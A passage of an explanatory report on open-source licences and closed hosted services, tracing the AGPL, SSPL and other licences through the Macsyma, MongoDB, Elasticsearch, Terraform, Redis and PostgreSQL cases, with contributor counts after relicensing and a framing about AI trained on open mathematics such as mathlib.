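# Open-source code in closed commercial services, and what it implies for AI trained on open mathematics

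## What open licences require and how mathematics is shared

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Much of ordinary computing depends on it. The operating system Linux runs most phones and web servers, and *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) calls it arguably open source's greatest triumph. For about twenty-five years, companies have also improved open programs and rented out the result over the internet without publishing their improvements. Some of the programs' authors have objected, and have tried new licences, appeals to good manners, and forks (separate projects that continue from an existing project's code).

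Mathematicians now report something similar. They share their papers online for free, and a growing number also write and share proofs that computers can check. AI companies train models on both, and many keep the resulting models private. Appropriation, in a sense that fits both software and mathematics, means building openly shared work into a product without sharing the product's own improvements or workings in return, and it can be lawful.

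Software authors had a legal instrument, the licence, as well as customs about what users of shared work owe. Mathematicians have many such customs but rather less law to rely on. What mathematicians can learn from the remedies that worked or failed in software depends largely on this difference.

### Copyright and permission

Programmers (or their employers) automatically own the copyright in the code they write. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, protection begins when an author fixes an original work in a tangible medium, and saving a file is enough. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to protect programs as literary works, under the treaty reproduced on the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* page. Code posted online without a licence is therefore still protected by copyright. According to Choose License's *No License*, a guide for programmers, nobody else may copy,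 distribute or change it without risking a lawsuit, although the terms of a site such as GitHub may let other users view it and make their own copy there.

A licence is permission with conditions attached. The conditions bind because a user who rejects them has no other permission to rely on. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), nobody has to accept the licence merely to receive or run a copy, but nothing else gives anyone the right to change the program or pass it on, so doing either without accepting it infringes the copyright. It follows that if the law lets people use a work without asking, as the American doctrine of fair use does for some purposes, the author's conditions have no force over that use. The Free Software Foundation accepts this in its *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, and adds that what counts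 as fair varies from country to country.

The two main families of open-source licences are permissive and copyleft. A permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. The *MIT License*, as listed in SPDX's standard catalogue of licences, allows anyone to use, copy, change, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, provided every copy or substantial portion includes the notices. A copyleft licence, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, also requires anyone who passes on a changed version to offer its source code, the text that programmers edit, under the same terms.

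Some companies instead publish their code under a source-available licence, which forbids some uses, usually selling the program as a competing service. Such a licence is not open source, because the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against particular users or purposes. Nobel and colleagues applied that definition to Llama 3.2, a downloadable AI model from Meta. Its licence withholds permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and that clause alone means the licence does not meet the definition.

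### One database under three licences

Suppose a company takes an open-source database program, rewrites the record lookup code to make it faster, and wants to earn money from the result. It can sell copies that customers install on their own machines, or it can offer a hosted service, running the program on its own machines and charging customers a monthly fee to use it over a network. The database's licence and the company's choice between these two options determine what it must publish.

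| Licence of the original database | The company sells copies | The company runs a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nothing, but the notices must stay in the copies | Nothing |
| GPL | The full source code of its improved version, for those who receive copies, under the GPL | Nothing |
| AGPL | The full source code of its improved version, for those who receive copies, under the AGPL | The full source code of its improved version, for the users of the service, free of charge, under the AGPL |

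The seller of GPL copies can charge any price and need not give the program to the general public. But it must supply the source of the whole improved program, not just a list of the changes. If it ships copies without the source, it must include a written offer to supply it, which anyone may take up. Any customer may then republish everything, so the seller can hardly keep the faster look-up secret once it has customers.

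A company that improves a GPL program and offers it only as a hosted service does not have to release its source, because the GPL requires this only when the company distributes copies. The Free Software Foundation confirmed this for a company running a modified GPL program on a web site, but added that serving the public is hardly "private" use and that requiring the company to release the source would be legitimate in that case. Making copies within one company does not count as distribution either, but giving them to contractors for use off-site does.

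The Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes that gap. The Free Software Foundation (2002) announced the first version together with Affero, a company that wanted it for its own web service. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a guide for first-time readers, explains the decisive clause. If you modify the program and your version lets people interact with it over a network, you must prominently offer all of those people its source from a network server at no charge.

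Both conditions must be met, so a company that hosts the program unchanged has no obligation to its users under this clause. The obligation covers the program and whatever the company has combined with it, but not separate programs running alongside it, so billing or backup software could remain private. The foundation distinguishes combined from separate programs by how closely they communicate, but says that judges will ultimately decide.

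### Who may change the terms

Relicensing means releasing later versions of a project under different terms. It needs the consent of everyone who owns the code, which can be many people because each contributor holds the copyright in their own part. In an example from the Free Software Foundation, X publishes a program under the GPL and Y contributes to the second version. X then needs Y's permission to release that version under a different licence. *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) describes a project whose owners wanted only to swap one open-source licence for another. They had to contact everyone who had ever contributed, which took several months.

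A contributor licence agreement removes the obstacle in advance. The contributor keeps the copyright but gives the project's operator a broad permission, which may include publishing the contribution under other licences. After the experience just described, the operators of Mr. DLib, an academic recommender system, required one from every developer. It lets the operator modify, sell or relicense the contribution, while the contributor remains free to use it anywhere else. A copyright transfer agreement goes further and transfers ownership, which *Good modelling software practices* (2024) compares to what scientific authors used to sign for journals. An operator may ask for either agreement without meaning to close the code. The Free Software Foundation, for example, asks contributors to its own programs to assign their copyright, on its lawyers' advice, so that it can enforce the GPL in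 court. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many projects use such agreements, and *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on licence management, lists their prevalence as a question for future work.

A company can relicense its code on its own if its staff wrote all of it or if it has broad enough agreements with outside contributors. Elastic did so in February 2021, when it moved its search program Elasticsearch from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to a choice of two source-available ones. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) notes that the company had never had many contributors beyond its own employees.

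A single owner cannot withdraw rights the public already has, so published versions keep their old licence and a fork can start from the last open version. A copyleft licence binds everyone except the owner who grants it, so the owner of a GPL program may sell a closed edition of the same code while no competitor can. This privilege matters much less under a permissive licence, since anybody may build a closed edition.

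### What training does with a text

Training turns a large body of text into an AI model. A company copies the texts onto its own machines and runs them through the model piece by piece. The model predicts what comes next, and when the prediction is off, software slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can produce outputs without the texts. Nobel and colleagues liken this to lossy compression, and to a cake whose exact ingredients nobody can work out, though a model can sometimes repeat a passage word for word. The owner may publish the weights, as Meta does with Llama. Outsiders can then adjust the model, but they would also need the training data to rebuild it. With a closed model, the owner keeps the weights, data and methods private and lets others use the model only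 through its own service, if at all. Like the hosted database's customers, a closed model's customers send in questions and get back answers but never receive a copy.

### How mathematicians share their work

A new result usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that its authors post before peer review. Most mathematicians use arXiv, a free public repository. Authors keep ownership of their papers and choose among several licences, ranging from a dedication to the public domain to a licence that gives arXiv little more than the right to distribute the paper. The choice has consequences for AI training. Authors then send the paper to a journal, where referees check the argument, often over many months. Mathematicians also share unsolved problems. David Hilbert's list of 1900 shaped much of the next century's work, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom now runs a website where anyone can read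 the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed.

A formal library is a collection of definitions and proofs written so that a computer can check them. Such libraries are older than arXiv, but for a long time mainly specialists worked on them. The main one today is mathlib, written in Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes how a person writes a proof line by line, and after each line Lean either accepts the step or indicates an error. People rely on mathlib because they cannot start from nothing each time. For example, Lean itself contains the natural numbers, but the definition of a prime number and the theorem that 2 is prime come from mathlib (*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*, 2025).

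By July 2026 mathlib held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to project statistics reported in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). It is open source under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Every contribution must be reviewed, which *Growing Mathlib* (2025) presents as a way to teach newcomers as well as to keep the library coherent. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on discovery in the age of AI, rates a proof that compiles against mathlib as at least equal to the strictest peer review. That holds for the proof, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the theorem its author had in mind.

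The Mizar community had to decide whether its library of formal mathematics, which dates from 1 January 1989, should be licensed as code or as text. Contributors had to assign their copyright to the Association of Mizar Users, but for two decades there were no written terms for what others could do with the contents. In *Licensing the Mizar Mathematical Library*, Alama, Kohlhase and colleagues (2011) recount that one of them, Josef Urban, was unsure whether he could lawfully put his translation of parts of the library into a collection for testing automatic theorem provers, a use with some commercial potential. They concluded that the library was both code and text. People can read a Mizar article as mathematics, but a computer cannot even parse it without the other articles it refers to, much as a program fails without its software libraries. By then, all the major formal libraries had chosen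 code licences, while arXiv and Wikipedia used document licences. The Mizar community decided to offer both kinds, the GPL and a Creative Commons licence with a similar share-alike condition. It left the copyright with the Association so that the terms could be revised, or a use that fitted neither licence could be authorised. Alama and colleagues expected better extraction algorithms to turn many documents into programs.

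None of these licences covers the theorem itself. The TRIPS treaty excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from copyright, and the American statute excludes every idea, principle and discovery, whatever form an author gives it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book about a new system for processing food. Copyright stops others from copying the book's text and pictures, but they are free to use the system. The Office's *Computer Programs* page explains that copyright in a program likewise does not cover its logic or algorithms. The rule is more awkward for mathematics, because nobody owns the part that others most want to use. A reader may take a theorem from a paper, restate it, prove it afresh by the same idea and sell the resulting book. The wording of the paper is under copyright, and so is a Lean file, though it is less clear how much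 of a three-line formal proof counts as its author's own expression.

A theorem's author relies instead on the custom of credit. Mathematicians name the person who proved a result and cite the paper they took it from, even when they have completely rewritten the argument. Referees ask for missing citations, and hiring committees and prize juries care a good deal about who proved what first. Nobody pays to use a theorem, and someone who omits the credit risks their reputation but not a lawsuit. Formal archives have adopted this custom. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of 7,043 Lean files, links its imported projects to the publications behind them and announces new results with attribution.

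The MIT licence makes a modest version of this custom a legal duty for code by requiring every copy of the code, or of a substantial part of it, to include the author's notice. An author can attach the same condition to the text of a paper or to a Lean file, but it will not bind a reader or company that uses only the mathematics.

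## Case histories of open code sold as closed services

### Macsyma and Maxima

One of the earliest recorded quarrels over closing shared code concerned Macsyma, a mathematics program. It manipulated formulas exactly, so a user who asked it to integrate an expression got a formula back. Researchers at MIT designed it in July 1968 and developed it until 1982, with money from several US government agencies. For years it ran almost only on MIT's machine, and outsiders reached it over Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

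In 1979 Richard Fateman's group at Berkeley wrote a version of the Lisp programming language that let Macsyma run on cheaper computers, and MIT had to decide who else could have a copy. *Re/ Richard Petti History*, a recollection apparently by Fateman, reports that over 50 sites used the Berkeley version under a strained temporary arrangement with MIT. The Berkeley group gave any new algorithms free to anyone who asked.

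In 1982 MIT licensed the program's commercial rights to the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which licensed them to Symbolics, a maker of computers for running Lisp. MIT also revoked the temporary licences. *History of Macsyma*, a draft whose writer asked participants to correct it, reports that Symbolics hired some of the MIT developers and released none of its changes. Its version also included some of Berkeley's work. Symbolics insisted on paying a royalty for Berkeley's Lisp system, which was free to everyone else, and the recollection's writer received a share. MIT owned Macsyma and could sell it. The program had never had an open-source licence, so none of this broke one.

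The Department of Energy, which had helped pay for Macsyma, obliged MIT to hand over a copy of the source code, also in 1982. Licences for that copy cost two to three thousand dollars, but buyers could read and change the code. William Schelter, a mathematician at the University of Texas, changed and maintained his copy for sixteen years before he got permission to publish it. The Energy Science and Technology Software Center's *DOE Authorization Letter* (1998), dated 6 October, allowed him to modify the program, distribute the result and let others do the same, and the centre's manager mentioned the GPL as a possible licence. The *Maxima Manual* dates the start of the public Maxima project to 2000. Schelter died the next year, and a group of users took over.

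The commercial version did worse. Its share of the market for such software fell from 70% in 1987 to 1% in 1992, and in 1999 a holding company bought it and withdrew it from retail sale. The University of Delaware's *Macsyma* page describes a campus licence that expired in September 2002 and that the university could find no way to renew. Maxima had a new release as recently as August 2026. But the programs that displaced Macsyma were Mathematica and Maple, which were also closed, and Maxima's users never received most of what the company had added. *Tensor Manipulation in GPL Maxima* (Toth, 2008) reports that when Toth first encountered Maxima, its packages for tensors (arrays of numbers used in geometry and physics) hardly worked. Volunteers repaired them and wrote a third package, compatible with the one in the commercial version, repeating work that someone had already done.

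### The service gap and the Affero licences

The draft history also names the end of MIT's Lisp and Macsyma work as a key reason Richard Stallman set up the Free Software Foundation. Under the foundation's GPL, a company in the position of Symbolics would have had to give its customers the source of its changes. But version 2 of the GPL dates from 1991, when software was distributed on floppy disks and tape, and its drafters did not foresee hosted services. Companies that sold such services were called application service providers, so the gap in the GPL became known as the ASP loophole.

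Accounts differ on when the company Affero approached the foundation. eWeek's *Last of the GPL Licenses Goes to Version 3* (2007) says Affero asked for help in 2000, while the Southern California Linux Expo's *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), a talk summary, gives the date as 2002. Affero did not exist until 2001, but its founder, Henry Poole, had discussed the problem with Stallman in Amsterdam in 2000, while working elsewhere on online learning. He returned to the foundation once he had a company that needed a licence.

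The first solution drew on a known programming puzzle, writing a program that prints its own source code. Kuhn (2007), in *stet and AGPLv3*, recalls an all-day meeting on 8 January 2002 with Stallman and the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, Eben Moglen. A few days later, Kuhn pointed out to Moglen that the GPL already forbade people to remove certain printed notices from a program. A licence could likewise forbid them to remove a feature that offers users the program's source. The foundation announced the resulting Affero licence on 19 March 2002. Affero's own software had a link on every screen for downloading the code, and Poole wanted a licence that would "weld the virtual door open". Kuhn later added a long footnote accusing Moglen of leaving him out of the story, so credit for the clause is in dispute.

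The foundation intended to put a similar clause into version 3 of the GPL, and the second draft included it as an option that an author could switch on. Smith (2007), in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, explains why the foundation, where he worked on licensing, dropped the option. The draft required particular ways of delivering source, which made little sense if someone changed the program to use a network protocol that cannot carry files. It also risked letting other burdensome terms into the GPL. A separate licence was simpler, and anyone who disliked the requirement could avoid code that came with it. FSFE's *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS* adds that many developers objected to the clause, and that the GPL would protect nobody if they refused to use it.

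GPLv3 therefore came out on 29 June 2007 with the gap still open, and AGPLv3 followed on 19 November. The new clause no longer depended on the original program having a download feature. The foundation also refused to limit it to web pages. *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007) explains that the clause covers any kind of interaction over a network, including multiplayer games, and that the source must include necessary libraries, since a company could otherwise hide its improvements in one. In the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, the foundation concedes that no licence can give people control over computing done with their data on someone else's server, even if they have the source.

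The Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the “ASP loophole”* describes almost exactly the dispute that would follow, in which a competitor downloads a developer's code, improves it and sells a rival service without sharing the improvements. Its writer hoped to see the new licence tested in the market, but few projects adopted it at first. RedMonk's *AGPL*, a post from a firm of industry analysts, gives an early count of 102,645 projects under the GPL and 159 under either version of the Affero licence.

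### What Google's ban suggests

Google forbids its engineers to use AGPL code in its products, or even to install an AGPL program on a work laptop without permission. Google's *AGPL Policy* explains that the company's main products are network services. Google fears that if one engineer carelessly made a product depend on AGPL code, it could have to publish the source of Search, Gmail, Maps or YouTube. The company calls its ban "aggressively-broad", and the ban goes further than the licence, whose network clause applies only to people who modify the program. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* sets a similar ban as the default, with rare exceptions.

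So the clause does deter companies from using the code, but a company that doesn't use it sends back no improvements either. The company may instead buy an exemption, and Google mentions that it sometimes has alternative licences. This has made the AGPL a sales tool, because an owner can offer the code free under terms that large companies dislike, then sell them different terms. Kuhn, who takes credit for the first Affero clause, complained in his 2013 talk that this was the licence's most common use and called it a corruption of the licence's purpose.

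Google also returned some code that no licence obliged it to return. RedMonk counted 965 changes that Google contributed to Linux over several kernel versions, fewer than IBM, Novell or Red Hat, and also reported patches to the MySQL database. The same post concedes that outsiders could not know what Google kept back. No court seems to have interpreted the network clause, so the companies are reacting to a risk of unknown size.

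A host can avoid the clause more easily than by banning AGPL software. Mitchell (2019), in *The Great Open Source Shake-Up*, quotes the lawyer Kate Downing, who observed that a company can avoid the AGPL's obligations by leaving the program unmodified or by putting layers of software between the program and the company's own code. Mitchell, also a lawyer, thought these weaknesses had become an open secret.

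### MongoDB and the Server Side Public License

The company behind MongoDB, a widely used database, had licensed it under the AGPL since 2009. On 16 October 2018 it announced its own licence for all later releases, including corrections to old versions. MongoDB (2018) quotes co-founder Eliot Horowitz complaining that cloud vendors could too easily capture all the value of software they had not developed "while contributing little back to the community". The company had spent about $300 million on research and development in a decade. In its *Server Side Public License FAQ*, it accuses "international cloud vendors" of testing the boundaries of the AGPL and says it preferred a new licence to litigation. The FAQ names no vendor and describes no incident, so readers cannot check the accusation.

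The Server Side Public License (SSPL) is the GPL with a new section 13. Under the AGPL, a host must publish only the program itself, and only if the host has modified it. Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the program's functions to others as a service, modified or not, must publish every program they use to run that service, including the software for monitoring, backup, storage and user accounts. The published code must be enough for someone else to set up the same service, and all of it must be available to everyone under the SSPL, free of charge. MongoDB owns its code, so it doesn't have to follow these terms for its own hosted product, Atlas.

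Few hosts could comply even if they wanted to, because they run a lot of software that belongs to others. Paul Wise (2018), writing on a Debian mailing list, thought the aim was to force Amazon to act. He wrote that Amazon could publish part of its infrastructure, stop offering MongoDB, pay, continue from an old version, or buy MongoDB's developer.

In January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service that it said imitated the responses of MongoDB 3.6, so that customers could keep using their existing MongoDB programs. MongoDB's chief executive, Dev Ittycheria, dismissed it as a poor imitation. However strictly MongoDB drafted section 13 of its new licence, a copyright licence could not stop Amazon from writing its own program to do the same job. Foster (2026) points out in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that nobody forked MongoDB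 in response to the new licence.

### Three ways to forbid a competing service

The Commons Clause, which several companies tried in 2018, is a paragraph that an owner adds to an ordinary open licence to take away the right to sell the software. It defines selling as charging others for a product or service whose value comes entirely or substantially from what the software does, and this includes fees for hosting, consulting or support. The company behind the database Redis applied the clause to some add-on modules that August, but not to Redis itself.

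The Business Source License (BSL), from the database company MariaDB, lets anyone copy, change and pass on the code and run it for testing. Production use (running it for real work) needs further permission, on terms each owner sets. HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, allows all production use except offering the software to others in competition with its own paid products. Each version moves to an open licence, named in advance, on a date the owner sets, at most four years after that version's release.

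The Commons Clause does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source because it forbids selling the software. The BSL does not meet the definition until each version's change date, and its text states that it is not an open-source licence.

The SSPL is the hard case because it forbids nothing outright but attaches a very heavy condition. Reviewers on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list doubted that anyone could meet it. MongoDB replied in *Approval: Server Side Public License, Version 1* that it did not read section 13 as covering the entire computing stack, but that it was difficult to draw an exact line in a licence meant for many programs. Horowitz (2018) submitted a revision that November in *Approval: Server Side Public License, Version 2*. Bruce Perens (2019), the definition's main author, still objected. Section 13 reached programs that ran alongside the database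 without being part of it, such as a web server. The definition bars a licence from restricting other software and from discriminating against a field of business, and Perens argued that section 13 did both, as rqosa (2025) recalls in *SSPL is a free license*. MongoDB withdrew the application in 2019. Two years later, the Initiative dismissed this and similar licences as "fauxpen" in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*.

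Not everyone accepts the ruling. *Imported Rant* (2024), a personal blog post, argues that the SSPL differs from the GPL only in a section that makes life harder for cloud providers, and that the Initiative's label serves those providers. Mitchell (2019), in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause*, argues more carefully that copyleft has always let people do as they like provided they share, and that the SSPL asks for more sharing, whereas the Commons Clause removes a permission. He thinks the open-source world missed a once-in-a-decade opportunity by treating the two alike. But if no commercial host can meet the SSPL's condition, it works as a ban on hosting, which is what MongoDB's commercial interest called for.

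### Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

The next three owners started with more permissive licences than MongoDB's, and each of their licence changes led to a fork. Most of the dates in the table come from Foster.

| Program | Earlier licence | New terms | Fork | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | AGPL | SSPL, October 2018 | None | None |
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | AGPL added, August 2024 |
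| Terraform | Mozilla Public License | BSL, August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | None listed by March 2026 |
| Redis | BSD | SSPL or Redis's own licence, March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | AGPL added, May 2025 |

Amazon began selling Elasticsearch, a search program, as a hosted service in 2015, which the Apache licence allowed. In January 2021 Elastic's chief executive, Shay Banon, complained about the hosting and also accused Amazon of using the Elasticsearch name for its own product and wrongly presenting the service as a collaboration. Elastic had filed a trademark suit over the name in 2019, which did not depend on the software licence. The two companies settled in 2022, after Amazon renamed the service.

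Amazon gave the opposite account. Its executive Adrian Cockcroft had written in 2019 that Elastic was mixing proprietary code into the open project, and that companies which start such projects should not change the rules midway. That year Amazon published its own fully open edition of Elasticsearch. When Elastic changed the licence, Amazon announced a fork of the last Apache version. It also pointed to more than 230 changes its engineers had contributed in 2020 to Lucene, the open search library inside Elasticsearch, though Elastic did not own Lucene. Wikipedia's *Server Side Public License* lists Logz.io, CrateDB and Aiven, smaller companies with businesses around Elasticsearch, among those that also committed to a fork. Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, thought the Open Source Initiative had picked the wrong target when it attacked Elastic.

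The dispute over Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from descriptions engineers write in text files, was among smaller companies. In August 2023, HashiCorp's co-founder Armon Dadgar objected to vendors that used open projects for their own commercial goals without contributing anything substantial. These vendors mostly sold services for running Terraform in teams. Several of them asked HashiCorp to reverse its change to Terraform's licence, and when it did not, they started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open projects. Foster found that OpenTofu's early developers had not contributed to Terraform, which gives some support to HashiCorp's complaint. People outside HashiCorp may also have found it hard to get changes accepted.

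Redis, a fast database that keeps its data in memory, fits the complaint least well. In March 2024 its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, argued that the largest cloud providers took most of the commercial sales while relying on Redis's investment and its community. But employees of Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent had been writing part of Redis for years, and one of its maintainers, Madelyn Olson, worked for Amazon. Eight days after Redis changed its license, she and other contributors, who already knew the code, launched Valkey with the Linux Foundation. Valkey continued from the last open version of Redis, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

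Redis also shows how little legal power outside contributors have under a permissive licence. They had contributed their code under the BSD licence, and the company owned the name and controlled the repository, so it could release the next official version on its own terms without asking them. The BSD licence also let them copy all the code released up to that point and develop it separately.

Foster reads these episodes as shifts of power, in which a vendor gains power over cloud providers and users by relicensing, and a fork takes some of it back. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), her later study of the three cases with Matt Germonprez, concludes that owners use accusations of freeriding to justify changing a project's rules unilaterally, and that members respond by leaving. An owner who complains of freeriding is therefore partly arguing for something the owner already wants to do, and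 a cloud provider that praises openness is likewise protecting a profitable service.

### The partial returns of 2024 to 2026

Elastic added the AGPL as a third choice for users in August 2024, and Redis did the same with version 8 in May 2025. Neither returned to its earlier permissive licence. Banon explained that Amazon was by then fully committed to its fork, that the confusion over names had mostly gone, and that relations with Amazon were good. Trollope wrote that the 2024 change had achieved its aim, because Amazon and Google now maintained a fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. By their own accounts, the restrictions led the big competitors to switch to other code but did not get them to contribute. After that, the owners lost rather little by offering an open licence, and the AGPL still deterred cautious companies such as Google.

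Companies still disagree about whether to restrict hosting. Botmonster Tech's *Chat2DB stopped being open source at version 5.3.0* (2026) reports that the makers of Chat2DB, a tool for querying databases, now forbid hosting it for outsiders or building it into a product, though companies may still use it internally for free. About a month later, the database company Antfly moved from the Elastic License to Apache 2.0. In *How Antfly learned to stop worrying and love Apache 2.0*, its chief executive, McDermott (2026), writes that he had feared a cloud provider would host the program before Antfly had built a business. He dropped the restriction because users wanted open source, and because he thinks a rival with AI coding agents could now write its own version anyway. DocumentDB had already shown that a large company could do so without such agents. No cloud provider has yet offered a competing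 hosted version of Antfly.

### PostgreSQL, which never changed its licence

PostgreSQL is a database that grew out of a research project at Berkeley. Volunteers and company employees have developed it since 1996 under a permissive licence much like MIT's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell it as a hosted service. Amazon also sells Aurora, which joins PostgreSQL to a private storage system, and it built its data warehouse Redshift from an old PostgreSQL version. MongoDB and Elastic objected to the same conduct, which has gone on for longer with PostgreSQL. Yet PostgreSQL's developers have never relicensed it and say they have no plans to. The cloud companies employ some of the people who write and review its code, although the licence does not require this.

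The usual explanation is that PostgreSQL has no single owner. Contributors keep their copyright, the development group is not a company, and by custom no one employer may supply more than half of its core team. Changing the licence of code with many owners is certainly slow. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has been moving from one open licence to another, which should be the easy kind of change. Its developers have accepted new contributions only under an Apache licence since 2019, but *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) reports that they have still not quite finished converting the older code.

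But scattered copyright cannot be the whole explanation, because Redis had many outside contributors and relicensed anyway. Putting a project under a foundation does not guarantee openness either. Foster describes how Buoyant, which sponsors the networking project Linkerd, put the stable releases behind a paywall, although the project belongs to a foundation and its code stays open. Perforce kept the licence of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, but made its development and releases private, and users forked it in response.

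Redis, Elastic, MongoDB and HashiCorp each controlled the official version of their software and depended on it for revenue, so a hosted copy from Amazon competed directly with what they sold. PostgreSQL has no such company. Its developers work for many employers, some of them cloud providers, and a new hosted service may even create jobs for them. The Free Software Foundation holds the copyright in many of its own programs and could relicense them alone, but it has no hosted product to protect and has kept them open. This suggests that the need for revenue matters at least as much as ownership, although two or three contrasting cases are weak evidence for separating the two.

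### Which disputes become known

Nearly everything above comes from disputes large or bitter enough for people to write about, and PostgreSQL is included only because it is successful. Foster and Germonprez chose their three cases because each had both a relicensing and a fork, so we cannot infer from their study how often relicensing leads to a fork, and MongoDB's did not lead to one. Chat2DB changed its licence much more quietly, and most software listings still describe it as open source. Other owners presumably considered a new licence and decided against it, or stopped maintaining their program when a cloud provider took their customers, without announcing it.

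We also cannot tell from these cases what the owners would have earned if they had kept their original licences, which we would need to know to test their complaint. Anyone can count the cloud providers' public contributions, but the dispute is over the improvements they kept private, and only the providers know how large those were.

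## Measurements of what relicensing changed

Owners who restrict a licence expect to recover income that cloud providers were taking, and their critics warn that contributors will leave. Public records allow a partial test of both claims. An open project's code repository records the author's name, email address and date for each batch of changes, called a commit. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish their revenue every quarter, but these records are much less detailed than those on contributors.

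### Who wrote the code before and after

For *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Dawn Foster counted the commits in the main repositories of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis and of the fork that followed each one. Commit records do not name employers, so her script took a person's employer from their GitHub profile or from any commit they had sent from a company email address. When neither worked, she searched LinkedIn and asked people in the projects. Because this was slow, she did it only for people with at least ten commits in a period in Elasticsearch and its fork, and at least five in the other projects.

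| Project and period | Owner's employees above the threshold | Their share of commits | Their share of added lines | Outsiders above the threshold | Their share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 67 | 92% | 96% | 3 | 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 91% | 96% | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year before | 21 | 82% | 93% | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 91% | 90% | 2 | 1% |
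| Redis, year before | 6 | 28% | 80% | 12 | 54% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 74% | 75% | 0 | 0% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because people below the threshold made the remaining changes.

Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no outside contributors to lose. At Terraform, only two outsiders made five or more commits in the year before the change, and they added 84 lines between them. Redis is the only one of the three that had enough outside contributors to test the claim about them, and they left. In its last year under an open license, twelve outsiders made 319 commits, nearly twice as many as the company's own staff. In the next six months a few of them made one to three commits, probably to finish work in progress, and none reached five. Five commits are harder to reach in six months than in a year, but that can hardly explain a fall from twelve people to none.

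The result also depends on what one counts, and line counts can be very misleading. Employees wrote 80% of the lines added to Redis that year, mainly because a few of their commits were very large. Google's employees added 41% of the new lines in the first six months of Valkey, the Redis fork, but about 28,000 of their roughly 40,700 lines came from two formatting changes.

Identifying contributors' employers matters even more. *Switching from Open Source to Cloud Protection License* (Koch 2023), a master's thesis at Delft, used email domains to do this. It found that Elastic's employees made between a quarter and a half of Elasticsearch's commits in the year before the licence change, compared with 92% in Foster's count. Many employees presumably commit from private addresses. Relying on email domains alone would therefore suggest that outsiders wrote most of Elasticsearch, and could lead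 researchers to look for the new licence's effect on an outside community that was actually very small.

### How the forks fared

Amazon's OpenSearch began almost as dependent on one company as Elasticsearch was. In its first year, seven Amazon employees added 80% of the new lines, and only two other people passed the threshold. In the year to September 2024, Amazon's share had fallen to 63% and six people outside Amazon passed the threshold, though one of them, at Aiven, wrote about three-quarters of the lines those six added.

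More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed the manifesto that asked HashiCorp to reverse its relicensing of Terraform, but only 31 people at 11 organisations made five or more commits in the first year of the OpenTofu fork. Employees of one company, Spacelift, made over half of the changes.

In its first six months, Valkey had 29 contributors with at least five commits. They came from 10 companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. In 2025, Foster extended the count to a full year and found 52 contributors from 13 companies, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. Part of that growth comes from the longer window, which gives people more time to reach five commits, but 30 of the 52 were new to the code.

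Foster's percentages imply that Redis received about 590 commits in its last open year and about 210 in the six months afterwards. The annual pace therefore fell by roughly 30%, although the company's own staff nearly doubled theirs. Over almost the same six months, she counts 441 commits by the organisations behind Valkey. Together the two projects received more commits in half a year than Redis alone had received in the whole year before, though some were presumably duplication or the renaming that any fork needs. The company lost its outside contributors, but they kept working on the code through Valkey. Because Valkey kept the permissive licence, Redis is allowed to copy its improvements.

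Few relicensed projects have led to a sizable fork. Between 2018 and 2024, when Foster wrote, vendors had moved about 18 projects to terms that were not open source. She found five forks that had lasted. All five followed decisions by three companies, two of which, Elastic and HashiCorp, had each relicensed two programs that users then forked. Her later talks add that Sentry, a tool for tracking software errors, changed its licence without a popular fork, as MongoDB had.

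In the 2026 version of her talk, Foster also estimates use from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks, and from the number of copies people make of a repository. By this measure, both the originals and the forks have users, and the originals lost some to the forks, more so where a foundation hosts the fork. She does not treat these counts as a sign of a project's health. They are a weak measure of use in this dispute, because a customer who rents Redis from a cloud provider has no reason to visit its repository.

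Foster did this work for CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project for measuring open-source communities. The foundation also hosts OpenTofu and Valkey, so her conclusion that foundation forks draw on a wider range of employers suits its interests. But she published her data and code, and the pattern is clear in the raw counts.

### Core, regular and occasional contributors

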